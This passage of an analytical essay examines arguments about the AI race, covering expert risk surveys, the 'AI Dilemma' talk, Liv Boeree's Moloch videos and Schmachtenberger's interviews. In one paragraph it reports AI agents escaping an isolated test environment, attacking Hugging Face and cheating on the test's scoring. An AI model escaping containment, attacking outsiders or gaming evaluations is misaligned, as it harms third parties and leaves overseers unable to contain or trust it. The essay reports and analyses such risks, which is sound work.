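Critics also suspect that worried people are more likely to answer such surveys. Self-selection can have a large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% before it started, compared with 16.2% among researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. AI Impacts tries to avoid this by paying respondents and not mentioning risk in its invitations. Grace also checked the 2023 respondents who had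 thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's. This is reassuring about the median, but it doesn't show how many of them gave 10% or more.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also includes the objection that such questions promote the idea they ask about. The two medians from 2022 show that wording clearly has some influence. AI Impacts has kept asking the question in several ways, and its later results show how much the answer varies.

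| Survey | Question | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment through inability to control AI | 10% | 50% |
| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, three versions | 5% or 10% | 41% to 51% |
| 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, three versions together | 10% | 51% |

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, and 2,778 people took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey's peer-reviewed report, gives the full range of 38% to 51%, and IFLScience, a popular science website, breaks it down by question. The researchers ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that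 1,489 people answered one of the three versions, and that 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least a 25% chance. Harris's "half" was therefore too high for three of the four questions in 2023, but about right for the fourth and for the newest survey.

The surveys do not support everything he concluded from the number. Hardly anyone would board the aeroplane in his analogy, but the researchers are divided about what to do about AI. When asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The questions about extinction also do not mention competition, so the answers cannot show that a race is the cause of the risk. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which consulted a different group of more than 270 experts, listed the AI race among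 the top five threats to humanity.

More researchers are concerned about the harms that filled most of the talk than about the one in its statistic. In the newest survey, 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

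The aeroplane comparison is shaky. Sundin argued in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to build a superintelligent AI, so asking about its risks was like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of a jumbo jet. Aircraft engineers can also base their estimates on tests and past crashes, while the AI researchers were guessing. Most respondents were not building the most advanced models, and the survey's organizers think researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

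Since then, some people who do work on such models have given estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. SMARTmania reports estimates of at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and about 50% from Irving. Both gave interviews to Palisade Research, a non-profit that recruited people through its own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number of safety staff. These people are the right kind of engineers for Harris's comparison, but a handful of volunteers cannot show what half of all such engineers think.

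### A film and a request

Harris used *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the effects of nuclear war on ordinary people in Kansas, to show that a society can face a danger in time. He said that 100 million Americans watched it, that Soviet viewers saw it in 1987, and that it helped both countries understand what they were heading for. After the American broadcast, the journalist Ted Koppel led a live discussion among officials, scientists and writers, and Harris played part of it. He and Raskin wanted a similar discussion of AI on national television, with the heads of the major laboratories, safety experts and representatives of the public. Harris did not want "five people at five companies" to decide for everyone.

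The film may well have changed opinions, but it is hard to say how much it changed policy. America and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to abolish their medium-range nuclear missiles, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power and wanted to spend less on weapons. The film alarmed the two governments that could sign such a treaty, whereas television viewers who worry about AI first have to persuade a government to restrain the companies.

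The main request was a modest one, to slow down the public release of large language models. Harris said that he and Raskin had asked the leading AI safety people they knew what would help most, and that all of them had given this answer. Research could continue under this proposal. Harris compared public release to above-ground nuclear testing, which people had managed to stop.

Meeting this request for slower release could protect Snapchat's users, but the companies could still compete just as hard in their laboratories. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty had a similar limit. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which greatly reduced fallout, but both superpowers kept developing new weapons through underground tests for decades.

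Delaying product releases would do little about loss of control, the danger in the opening statistic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to cheat on it. Because the agents were being tested and were not part of a public product, a release delay would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

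### Would America lose to China?

Harris expected people to object that if American companies slow down, "aren't we just going to lose to China?" He agreed that America should not lose, but gave several reasons why slower release would help it win. He argued that reckless release weakens the country that allows it, as he thought social media had, because a democracy cannot work if its citizens no longer share a picture of reality. The Chinese government considered language models unsafe and was keeping them from its own people. Raskin said the government could not stop the models from generating text about Tiananmen Square, where the army killed protesters in 1989. Chinese developers also followed American ones, so American releases helped them catch up. Raskin gave the example of a model that Facebook had meant only for researchers, which somebody leaked within days. American export controls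 on advanced chips were also slowing China's progress.

The claim about reckless release changes the payoffs. Suppose that rushing costs a country 2 points in damage to its own society. If its rival tests, the country gets 2 by rushing and 3 by testing. If its rival rushes, it gets 0 by rushing and 1 by testing. It does better by testing whatever a rival such as China does, so it can act without a treaty. The companies are still in the trap, since they keep the profits and the public bears the damage, but a national law can deal with that. This is a good answer as long as the damage is larger than the advantage. That is plausible for a chatbot that misleads voters or children, but much less plausible for an AI that gives an army or a spy agency a clear lead.

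Harris and Raskin's remarks about Chinese caution soon went out of date. The Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a week after the talk, but at first only invited users could try it. New Chinese rules for public AI services came into force in August 2023, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of that month. Chinese companies also found ways to censor their models. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, usually refuses to discuss the Tiananmen killings.

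The claim that Chinese developers follow American ones has held up better. In September 2024, OpenAI presented o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming, according to DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek did this without an open or leaked copy of o1, which OpenAI had neither published nor explained in detail. OpenAI then said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, even a closed product helps rivals once the public can use it, which supports the case for slower release.

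But DeepSeek also let anyone download R1, and during 2025 Chinese companies published many of the strongest open models. Developers in other countries, including America, began building on them. Holding back American open models would therefore deprive Chinese developers of much less than it would have in 2023.

American export controls evidently made DeepSeek's work harder, but they did not keep it from coming close to the leading American models in early 2025. DeepSeek said that it trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

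The answer to the China objection also conflicts with other parts of the talk. If Chinese companies depend on American releases, a leading company could slow its followers by holding back, so one player would have more influence over the race than Raskin's rule implies. Harris also told the audience that America could do its research "as fast as possible" and keep its lead. The speakers were recommending a way to stay ahead of China, even though their own rule was that a race without coordination ends in tragedy.

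### The missing agreement

Harris said that the companies could not stop on their own and needed "some kind of negotiated agreement", as in nuclear de-escalation. He did not say who would negotiate it, what it would forbid, how anyone would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Nuclear agreements use inspectors and satellites for such checks. An agreement among competing companies to delay their products could also break competition law unless a government approved it.

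In the talk, Raskin did pass on two specific ideas that other people had proposed to him. One was a "know your customer" rule, which would require companies to find out who somebody was before giving them access to a new model. This could prevent leaks like Facebook's and make misuse harder, but companies that check their customers can still race each other. The other was liability, under which a company would have to pay if somebody caused harm with a model it had released or let leak. Raskin compared this to parents paying for what their child breaks in a supermarket.

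Liability could do more than the speakers claimed. In the two-company game, damages of more than one point would act as the penalty that makes both companies test, even without an agreement between them. This works only if a court can trace the harm to a particular model and the company can afford to pay. Those conditions are realistic for fraud or for bad advice to a child. Liability fails for the largest catastrophes, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

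Harris also wanted AI makers to prove their products were safe before release, as drug and aircraft makers must. The Center for Humane Technology repeated in its notes to the podcast version, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), that the burden of proof should fall on the makers and not on citizens. Drug companies complete their trials despite fierce competition because a regulator can keep an untested drug off the market. A similar regulator for AI could have solved the problem Harris described, at least within one country. He and Raskin made the comparison but did not call for such a regulator, and Harris told the audience, "We don't know what the answers are."

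## Liv Boeree's Moloch videos and TED talk

Liv Boeree built her work around "Moloch", a word Harris and Raskin did not use in "The AI Dilemma". Alexander's essay had inspired her to make videos about multipolar traps, starting with everyday examples such as Instagram photos. By the end of 2023 she had applied the same reasoning to AI companies in a TED talk.

Boeree learned poker in 2005 on a television game show, which she entered because she was in debt after university. She won a European Poker Tour title in 2010 and retired from the professional game in 2019. Poker only moves money between players, while her videos are about a worse kind of game, in which competing leaves the players with less in total.

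### From Instagram to TED

"Moloch: The Beauty Wars" is about AI filters that make people look more attractive in photographs. The interview channel Rebel Wisdom linked to it alongside a conversation in which Boeree used Moloch to explain existential risk. In January 2023, the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless also listed it among the resources for its episode *Why Can't We Have Nice Things*. "The Media Wars" is about news organizations.

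In August 2022 Boeree talked to Lex Fridman for about three and a half hours. She said she was still trying to understand Moloch deeply enough to explain it. The chapter list for the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Liv Boeree* shows about half an hour on Moloch and, much later, only ten minutes on AI. dkomanov (2022), a listener who published notes on the interview, recorded the filters as the first example of Moloch.

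The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large risks, published the podcast episode *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* on 16 March 2023, six days before its open letter asking AI laboratories to pause. The conversation began with Moloch and beauty filters and turned to AI only near the end, after 33 minutes.

Boeree's own audience was modest. In January 2026, Stormy AI's *YouTube Influencers*, a marketing database, listed her channel with about 116,000 followers and an average of 36,600 views per video, but one conversation with Schmachtenberger, Win-Win Podcast's *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023), passed 265,000. TED, whose YouTube channel has millions of subscribers, offered her a larger platform. She spoke at its conference on AI in October 2023, and TED put the talk online on 9 November.

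### How a beauty filter becomes a trap

Suppose ten women each post a photo every day to the same followers, who give 1,100 likes a day in total. The photos are equally good, so each woman gets 110 likes. Then Instagram offers a free filter, and a filtered photo attracts twice as many likes as a plain one.

1. One woman uses the filter. She now gets 200 likes and each of the others gets 100.
2. The others see their numbers fall. Any of them can win likes back by filtering too, so they do.
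3. When all ten use the filter, each is back at 110 likes. Nobody has an advantage any more.
4. A woman who now goes back to plain photos drops to about 58 likes, because the other nine still use the filter.

Using the filter can also make a woman like her own face less. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Boeree recalled applying a filter to a photo she liked, then looking at the original again and no longer liking it. If feeling worse about her own face is as bad for each woman as losing 30 likes, all ten are worse off than before the filter existed. Yet each still has a reason to use it, because she would lose about 52 likes if she alone stopped.

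Boeree thought most women would say that filters do not make them feel better about themselves, though this was a guess and some people surely enjoy them. In her TED talk she went further and blamed filters for body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, among young people. Milder harm is enough to create the trap, as long as it outweighs the pleasure people get from the filter but is too small to make any one of them give up the likes.

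Boeree also illustrates this pattern with a stadium crowd. A few people at the front stand up to see better, so the people behind them must stand too. Soon everyone is standing, with sore feet and the same view as before. The crowd is too large and noisy to agree to sit down.

Unlike anyone in the stadium, Instagram profits from the trap and can also end it. Boeree pointed out in the talk that platforms have a reason to promote filters, since filtered photos bring more engagement and advertising revenue. In January 2025 Instagram's owner, Meta, removed effects made by outside developers, including many beauty filters, without users having to coordinate. Boeree could reply that Instagram is in its own trap with TikTok and Snapchat, and that it will not often give up something its users like.

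Her argument about news is similar. Headlines that make readers afraid or angry spread fastest, and editors copy rivals who use them, so more competition between outlets, which should have improved journalism, leaves readers trusting all of them less. Sensational headlines are much older than the internet, however, and the argument explains advertising-funded websites better than subscription newspapers, since a subscriber who feels cheated can cancel. How an outlet earns its money may therefore matter more than how many rivals it has, which is consistent with Boeree's view that the rules of a competition decide whether it does harm.

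### From filters to AI companies

Boeree (2023) moved from filters and news to AI in *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*. The steps are nearly the same, as the table shows.

| | Beauty filters | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| **What they compete for** | Likes and followers | Computing power, funding and talented staff |
| **The shortcut** | Filter the photo | Spend less time on safety testing |
| **Who gains first** | The first users | The company that releases first |
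| **Why others follow** | Plain photos get fewer likes | A slow company may fall behind a less careful one |
| **The result** | Nobody gains likes, and people like their faces less | Nobody gains a lead, and the AI is less safe |

Companies need a great deal of expensive computing power to train stronger models, and investors are more willing to pay for it if a company can show them something impressive. A company that delays a release for testing can therefore fall behind on its next model too. Video Highlight's *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, a summary of the talk, reports Boeree's view that most AI companies put their investors' short-term demands ahead of their benevolent missions.

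She illustrated the problem with a chief executive who believes their own team can build powerful AI safely. But if the team goes too slowly, a less cautious team may deploy its system first. The executive therefore takes more risks, even after warnings about rushing.

An AI executive who fears that a rival's system will be more dangerous can sincerely believe that racing is the responsible choice, so concern about safety can add to the race. Instagram users who filter their photos have no equivalent motive. Boeree told Greenberg that the race to AGI once had a single entrant, Google DeepMind, until OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined. The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as a reason for starting their companies.

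Influencers suffer much of the harm from filters themselves, though their followers are harmed too, whereas a badly tested AI may mostly harm people outside the company.

Her case for slowing down depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. In *Liv Boeree*, a January 2024 podcast interview with the cardiologist Eric Topol, she said that if aligning powerful AI with human values were trivially easy, more competition would be welcome because everyone would reach a good outcome sooner. She had not yet seen a convincing argument that the current direction was good for humanity. People who think alignment is easy can accept all her points about game theory and still prefer a faster race.

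### Healthy and unhealthy competition

Boeree told Greenberg that Moloch is "like the God of unhealthy competition or negative sum games". She considers competition healthy when each competitor's rewards align with what is good for everyone. Her examples include teams at the CERN physics laboratory that competed to find the Higgs boson and then checked each other's results, and car makers that compete to build safer cars.

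By this definition, the same contest can be healthy or unhealthy depending on its rewards. Social media companies compete for the time people spend on their apps, and Boeree considers this competition harmful. If they earned more by explaining difficult subjects well, their competition would benefit everyone. Deciding what is good for everyone is the hard part, and she admitted that it requires moral philosophy.

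The Olympic Games fall between the two. Boeree thinks they bring the world together, but they also tempt athletes to take banned drugs, especially when they cannot tell who else is cheating. She imagined a runner who thinks each of 30 opponents has a 5% chance of doping. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one opponent is doping is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The runner may then decide that the race is already unfair and cheat too. Similarly, an AI company may cut its tests because it suspects that some rival has done so, even if every rival is still testing.

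Boeree therefore wants better information as well as penalties. She was excited by zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let one party prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg mentioned a proposal to use related methods in nuclear disarmament, so that a country could prove a warhead is real without revealing its design. AI companies guard their models closely, so a similar method would be valuable to them if it could show that they had run the tests they promised, though it would not establish which tests were good enough.

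Greenberg asked whether Moloch was a source of many of the world's biggest problems. Boeree answered that it was arguably *the* source, and added, "I've heard it be described as the generator function" of many catastrophic risks. She did not say where she had heard this, but the most likely source is Schmachtenberger, since the phrase is his and she had recorded a long conversation with him earlier that year that included a chapter on the metacrisis. In her conversation with Topol, she also asked how society could avoid "tyranny or self-terminating chaos", which is close to Schmachtenberger's two attractors.

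She therefore passed on more of his theory than Harris and Raskin had in March 2023. She attributed climate change, deforestation, the loss of trust in news and the race to AGI to a single cause. In May 2023 she and Harris appeared together at Summit at Sea, an event for entrepreneurs and other invited guests. Summit advertised their talk as explaining what climate change, political polarization, nuclear proliferation and the race to AGI have in common. The two channels through which the race argument spread were thus in direct contact, and Harris helped present the broader claim two months after leaving it out of "The AI Dilemma".

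But Boeree simplified the theory by making rivalry almost the only generator function, when Schmachtenberger counts it as one of two or three. This overstates the role of rivalry. When Greenberg gave the example of a serial killer who enjoys hurting people, Boeree agreed that sadism falls outside Moloch. A company with no competitors could also lose control of an AI because nobody knew how to make it safe. Rivalry would make such an accident more likely, but it would not be the only cause.

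### A name and a face

Economists and political scientists call these situations coordination problems, social dilemmas or the tragedy of the commons, among other terms. Boeree finds these terms too abstract. She told Greenberg that it helps to have "a bad guy with a name and a face", like the final enemy in a video game, and he agreed that people find it easier to rally against an enemy than against an abstraction. The story also shows what the competitors have in common. Like the worshippers of Moloch, who give up their children for victory in war, editors give up their integrity for clicks and AI companies give up safety tests for speed.

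The name Moloch does help people notice a trap in an unfamiliar field. Someone who has understood the filter example can look at any competition and ask who took the shortcut first, why the others followed, and what they all lost.

Calling different problems by the one name Moloch makes them look more alike than they are. Meta can remove a filter by itself, two nuclear powers need inspections, and farmers who clear the Amazon need another way to earn a living. Boeree says she receives many emails from strangers with ideas for solving Moloch, and that a lot of the ideas are not viable. The Bankless episode includes a chapter called "Moloch Isn't One Thing", so people in her circle were already discussing this difficulty.

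Blaming a monster can also obscure who benefits from these contests. Boeree calls them lose-lose, but Instagram makes money from filtered photos, and chip makers do from every company in the AI race. They have good reasons to keep the game as it is. People who want to change the rules need to know who will oppose them, and they can't learn that from the name "Moloch".

### Would a careful leader keep the job?

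In the TED talk, Boeree said that smart regulation might help with AI but that the people running the companies had the most influence. She called for leaders who would reverse Moloch's rules and sacrifice some of their own success for the common good.

Boeree then posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, and asked for feedback. A commenter who worked on AI alignment and game theory praised almost all of it but doubted this part, because leaders who refused to race might achieve nothing. For example, they "would just get fired if they tried". The commenter thought that what leaders stood to lose by refusing mattered more than their willingness to refuse, and that people should try to reduce those losses.

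Boeree largely accepted this point in her interview with Topol. She said the problem was both the mindset of the people building AI and the game they were in. Even perfectly enlightened leaders would face rivals who might be less careful. She had also described to Greenberg two ways out of a trap, which were changing the rules or persuading the people inside to accept a small personal loss. Both seemed to her about equally impossible for a problem as large as the state of the news media.

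A chief executive's risk of dismissal varies between companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot remove him, but most chief executives lack this protection. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman eight days after TED published the talk, but he returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board said he had not been candid with it, so the case is not a clear test of what happens to a leader who slows down. His return shows that employees can overrule the people formally in charge, so a cautious leader would also need their support.

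Companies may also have more freedom than the Moloch story suggests. The notes to another podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, include a comment by the writer Gwern, who objected to comparing corporations to superintelligent AI. He argued that corporations face "only the weakest forms of natural selection", so good and bad ones coexist for a long time. If he is right, a company that pays for extra testing will not necessarily go out of business. A rich company such as Google can survive a delay that might ruin a start-up.

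Boeree resisted one such trap when she stopped using beauty filters. She spoke publicly about why and gained followers as a result. She concluded that traps differ in strength, since an influencer can do without a filter but the United States could not safely ignore Soviet nuclear weapons. Her success may be hard to copy, because giving up filters makes a more interesting story for a well-known speaker than for an ordinary teenager. Similarly, an AI company known for caution might attract customers and staff, but only while caution distinguishes it from its competitors.

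### Do players deserve any blame?

Boeree ended the TED talk by telling her audience to change the game instead of hating the players, because the real enemy was Moloch, not any particular company or executive. In *If moloch were to go to therapy*, Wilson quotes someone who welcomed this idea because it "does not point fingers and lay blame" and took away some of their shame and guilt.

That relief may be healthy for a person who feels guilty about using plastic packaging, but it is less welcome in an executive deciding whether to release an AI before its tests are finished. If the game is responsible for everything, nobody inside it has a reason to behave better, and people can blame Moloch for choices that competition did not force on them.

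Boeree told Greenberg that a trap often starts because a few people are selfish enough to take the shortcut first, so she talks about their psychology as well as the system. She said people in a trap should feel enough guilt to act, but not so much that they freeze.

Boeree also criticised one executive in the talk, without naming him. Topol identifies him as Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who had said of Google, "I want people to know we made them dance." The remark reminded Boeree of herself as a young poker player. She thinks a ruthless attitude is fine at a poker table, where everyone has chosen to play and the losses stay within the game, but she does not want it in people building something that might be more powerful than any human and that they may not be able to control.

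Microsoft's launch of its new Bing supports her distinction between starting a race and joining one. Google had by then been working on a chatbot for years without releasing it to the general public. Google could reasonably claim that it had to respond, but Microsoft had chosen to put pressure on its rival and was proud of it. One can therefore blame Nadella for that choice and still want rules that would restrain anyone in his job. The slogan about not hating the players leaves out the blame, and it is easier to remember than the qualifications Boeree gives in interviews.

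### A race to the top

Boeree suggests that the companies could keep competing, but over meeting safety standards and commitment to alignment research, so that a company would gain status by being careful. She also pointed to past agreements, mentioning in the talk the recovery of the ozone layer and the reduction in nuclear weapons. She told Greenberg that the number of weapons had fallen from about 60,000 to 13,000 in 30 years. Her other example was the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. Governments made all these agreements, so these examples are better evidence for treaties than for a voluntary contest between companies.

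Car safety is a closer comparison. Carmakers compete on it partly because independent organizations crash-test cars and publish the results, and because buyers want to survive an accident. People who buy AI have less reason to reward safety. A customer who wants help with code cannot easily tell whether the model might help somebody make a biological weapon, and most of the benefit of preventing that would go to other people. Even carmakers protect their customers better than they protect pedestrians, for whom large, heavy cars are more dangerous.

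The summary under Boeree's forum post gives Anthropic's scaling policy as an example of a step in the right direction. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023. It tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities and committed the company to pausing if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within the next eight months, as one would hope in a race to the top. But a company can easily copy a framework and may still find its commitments very hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

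Topol recalled that Boeree had given OpenAI some credit for putting 20% of its resources towards alignment, but had warned that such promises were only words so far. The promise was of computing power for a new research team, which OpenAI disbanded in May 2024.

Boeree had told Greenberg that escaping most traps requires both people who understand the problem and a way to enforce rules, so that selfless competitors know they will benefit and selfish ones know they will be penalized. The companies' promises had no such enforcement. A company that broke its word might lose some trust, but no regulator would fine it or block its next model.

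## Long-form interviews in 2023 and after

TED limits most speakers to 18 minutes, so Boeree could explain the trap but little of the theory around it. A long-form interview, a recorded conversation of one to several hours with little editing, gives a guest time for both. Schmachtenberger gave three such interviews about AI in the spring of 2023 and discussed the metacrisis by name in all of them.

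Schmachtenberger's hosts let him talk at length before he reached AI. According to the chapter list of Civilization Emerging's *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, he and Boeree spent about 14 minutes on the metacrisis and turned to AI development only after 58 minutes. With Curt Jaimungal, a Canadian filmmaker who hosts a podcast on physics and philosophy, he took almost two hours to reach AI, according to the chapters of Theories of Everything's *Ai Risks & The Metacrisis*. The third host, Nate Hagens, is a former college professor who speaks mainly about energy and the environment. In The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), Hagens asked after 41 minutes what the odds were that they would never get to artificial intelligence. Schmachtenberger said "Low", but took another hour to reach the main argument.

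Factual errors can easily go uncorrected in a conversation like this. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that a Google program had learned chess by playing itself a trillion times in three hours, and had then beaten the best earlier program by roughly 38 to 0, with some ties. Google's researchers reported that it played itself 44 million times in about nine hours, then won 28 games and drew 72. Schmachtenberger also called OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, although Microsoft was only a large investor. Neither error undermines his argument, but Hagens was new to the subject and didn't correct them.

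### Capitalism as a paper-clip maximizer

Boeree published her interview on 30 March 2023, and it became the first episode of the Win-Win Podcast. The interview's central idea comes from a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paper clips turns everything on Earth into paper clips, including the people. AI researchers call such a system misaligned, because its goal differs from what humans want.

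Schmachtenberger thinks capitalism is already a misaligned superintelligence. A briefing on the conversation, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, compares it to the hypothetical AI that turns the world into paper clips. Capitalism's goal is to turn as much of the world as possible into capital, and it relies on the intelligence of the people in it to do so. When someone finds a new way to profit from a forest or a teenager's attention, others copy the method.

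The comparison makes the paper-clip story easier to believe for people who doubt that machines will ever rebel. It also moves the danger into the present, because if the economy is already optimizing for the wrong goal, an AI that only makes the economy more effective does harm long before anyone builds artificial general intelligence. Schmachtenberger sees the race between AI laboratories as another product of the same system.

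But Bostrom's machine would resist any attempt to change its goal, while governments have often changed what companies may do for profit. Schmachtenberger gave an example himself when he returned to Hagens's podcast in July 2024 (The Great Simplification, 2024). He described how companies put lead into petrol and how governments intervened only after it had damaged the intelligence of a whole population. He concluded that the makers of a technology that might cause irreversible catastrophe should have to prove it safe first. He is right about the delay, since companies began adding lead in the 1920s and the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021. Yet the countries that banned it kept their markets and went on competing with each other. The case therefore strongly supports earlier regulation but gives little support to the view that nobody can correct the system.

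Schmachtenberger ended the conversation by asking the people who build technology to take arguments about risk as seriously as arguments about opportunity. He also asked for more international cooperation on AI.

### Intelligence without wisdom

Hagens recorded his interview on 4 May 2023 and published it on 17 May, the same day as Jaimungal's. He calls the world economy the superorganism because it consumes energy and materials to grow and nobody steers it. He and Schmachtenberger had already recorded five conversations connecting this idea to the metacrisis, and in this one they added AI.

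Schmachtenberger defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and then asked whose goals AI would achieve. His argument has four premises:

1. An organization builds AI to serve its own goals. A public company wants profit, and an army wants an advantage over other armies.
2. Competition decides which goals survive. Groups that care about nature or future generations lose to groups with narrower aims.
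3. Narrow goals leave out costs to other people, to nature and to the future.
4. A more capable AI achieves the goals faster and on a larger scale, so the costs grow too.

It follows that more capable AI will do more damage even if it always obeys its users. This concern differs from the fear that AI will escape human control.

He supported the point about competition with a thought experiment about the plough. One people believes in the spirit of the buffalo and refuses to castrate the animal and whip it across a field. Their neighbours are willing to, and they get more food, have more children and survive more bad winters. In the end everyone ploughs, because a technology that gives an advantage "becomes obligate".

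People can pursue narrow goals without being greedy. Schmachtenberger imagined a United Nations agency whose budget depends on how many hungry people it feeds. The agency can feed more people by using fertilizers that kill life in the sea. Managers who use them are doing a decent job by the measure they have, and those who refuse may lose their funding.

He described a second way in which competition makes AI dangerous. In the two-company game, both companies understand the danger and rush anyway. Here, the people who understand it drop out, either spending their money on safety analysis or deciding not to build the product and ending up in a small non-profit. People who see mainly the opportunity reach the market first and use their revenue to influence the rules. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous product to be safe. If their errors are independent,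 the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Better information would help in this case, but not in the two-company game, where both companies already know the risk.

In this theory, AI matters more than other inventions because people can combine it with all of them. AI can help design drones, drugs, advertisements and better chips for AI, whereas a nuclear weapon does not help anyone design a drone. Armies call a technology with civilian and military applications "dual use", and Schmachtenberger called AI "omni use". A program that finds medicines in a chemical database can also find poisons, so each useful product makes harmful projects easier for someone else. He therefore set AI apart from the other dangers on the list and called it "an accelerant to all of them". The exception was an AI that escapes human control, which he counted as a separate danger.

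### Does a more capable AI do more damage?

The weakest step is the claim that the damage grows with capability, because a better system might feed the same number of people with less fertilizer. Schmachtenberger agreed that AI could improve crops, batteries and supply chains, but he and Hagens replied with the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Efficiency makes energy cheaper to use, so people find new uses for it. Schmachtenberger said AI could likewise make mining cheaper and open up deposits that are not worth digging today.

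Hagens said that since 1990, energy efficiency had risen by 36% and energy use by 63%. If so, output grew to about 2.2 times its 1990 level (1.36 × 1.63). Without the efficiency gain, the same output would have taken 2.2 times as much energy as in 1990, instead of 1.63 times. Efficiency therefore raised energy use only if output would have grown by less than 63% without it. That would mean efficiency caused about half of the growth since 1990, which is possible but does not follow from the two figures.

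In another interview that spring, Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a more precise version of the argument. He mentioned a colleague's mathematical proof that pursuing one goal for too long eventually makes things worse. To see why, suppose a town has 10 fields for factories and forest, and its well-being is the number of factory fields multiplied by the number of forest fields.

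| Factory fields | Forest fields | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A town planner who counts only factories illustrates Schmachtenberger's fear. The planner does the town a great deal of good at first. A weak planner may never convert more than five fields to factories, but a very capable one converts ten and ruins the town without disobeying anybody. The example explains how people can have good experiences with a technology for years before it harms them.

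In the same example, a law could remedy the problem. If it reserves five fields for forest, even the most capable planner stops at 25. The United States passed a similar law in 1990, capping the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit. Over the next three decades, their emissions fell by more than 90% while the country generated more electricity. Cheap natural gas helped, but the cap prevented growth from cancelling the improvement.

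So the argument depends on whether rules can still constrain a more capable planner. An AI that helps a company produce more can also help it find loopholes and lobby for weaker laws. Schmachtenberger has good reason to worry about that, especially between countries, where no court can enforce a cap. He told Hagens that a state can protect a national forest because its police are stronger than the logging companies, and that nobody has that kind of power over states.

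### What wisdom would have to do

Schmachtenberger's own remedy goes beyond laws to wisdom, by which he means the ability to notice when improving a list of measurements differs from doing what one should. He thinks no such list can capture everything that matters. If a government that measures economic growth starts measuring equality and carbon emissions too, an optimizer will still sacrifice whatever is missing from the list. He discussed this with Jaimungal for an hour, in a chapter titled *"Finitely Describing What's 'Good'" is the alignment problem*.

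This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to write human values into a machine, but less so for institutions designed to correct their mistakes. A constitution is also a finite text, and judges and voters correct it when it produces bad results. Developers of language models train them partly on people's judgements of particular answers, rather than writing out a complete list of values. Those judgements can be mistaken or shallow, so a gap remains, but people can keep narrowing it without a complete list.

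Schmachtenberger said that a group can safely build a general AI only if its own goal is the thriving of all life, and that neither a company under pressure for profits nor a state competing with other states has that goal. His view differs from the race argument, which treats competition between developers as the problem, so that an agreement among them could solve it. If he is right, such an agreement only gives people time to replace the institutions that build AI. But makers with narrow goals do produce safe things. An insulin manufacturer wants profit, and inspectors, courts and customers make it consider the patients. It is harder to prevent harm to people who are neither customers nor voters.

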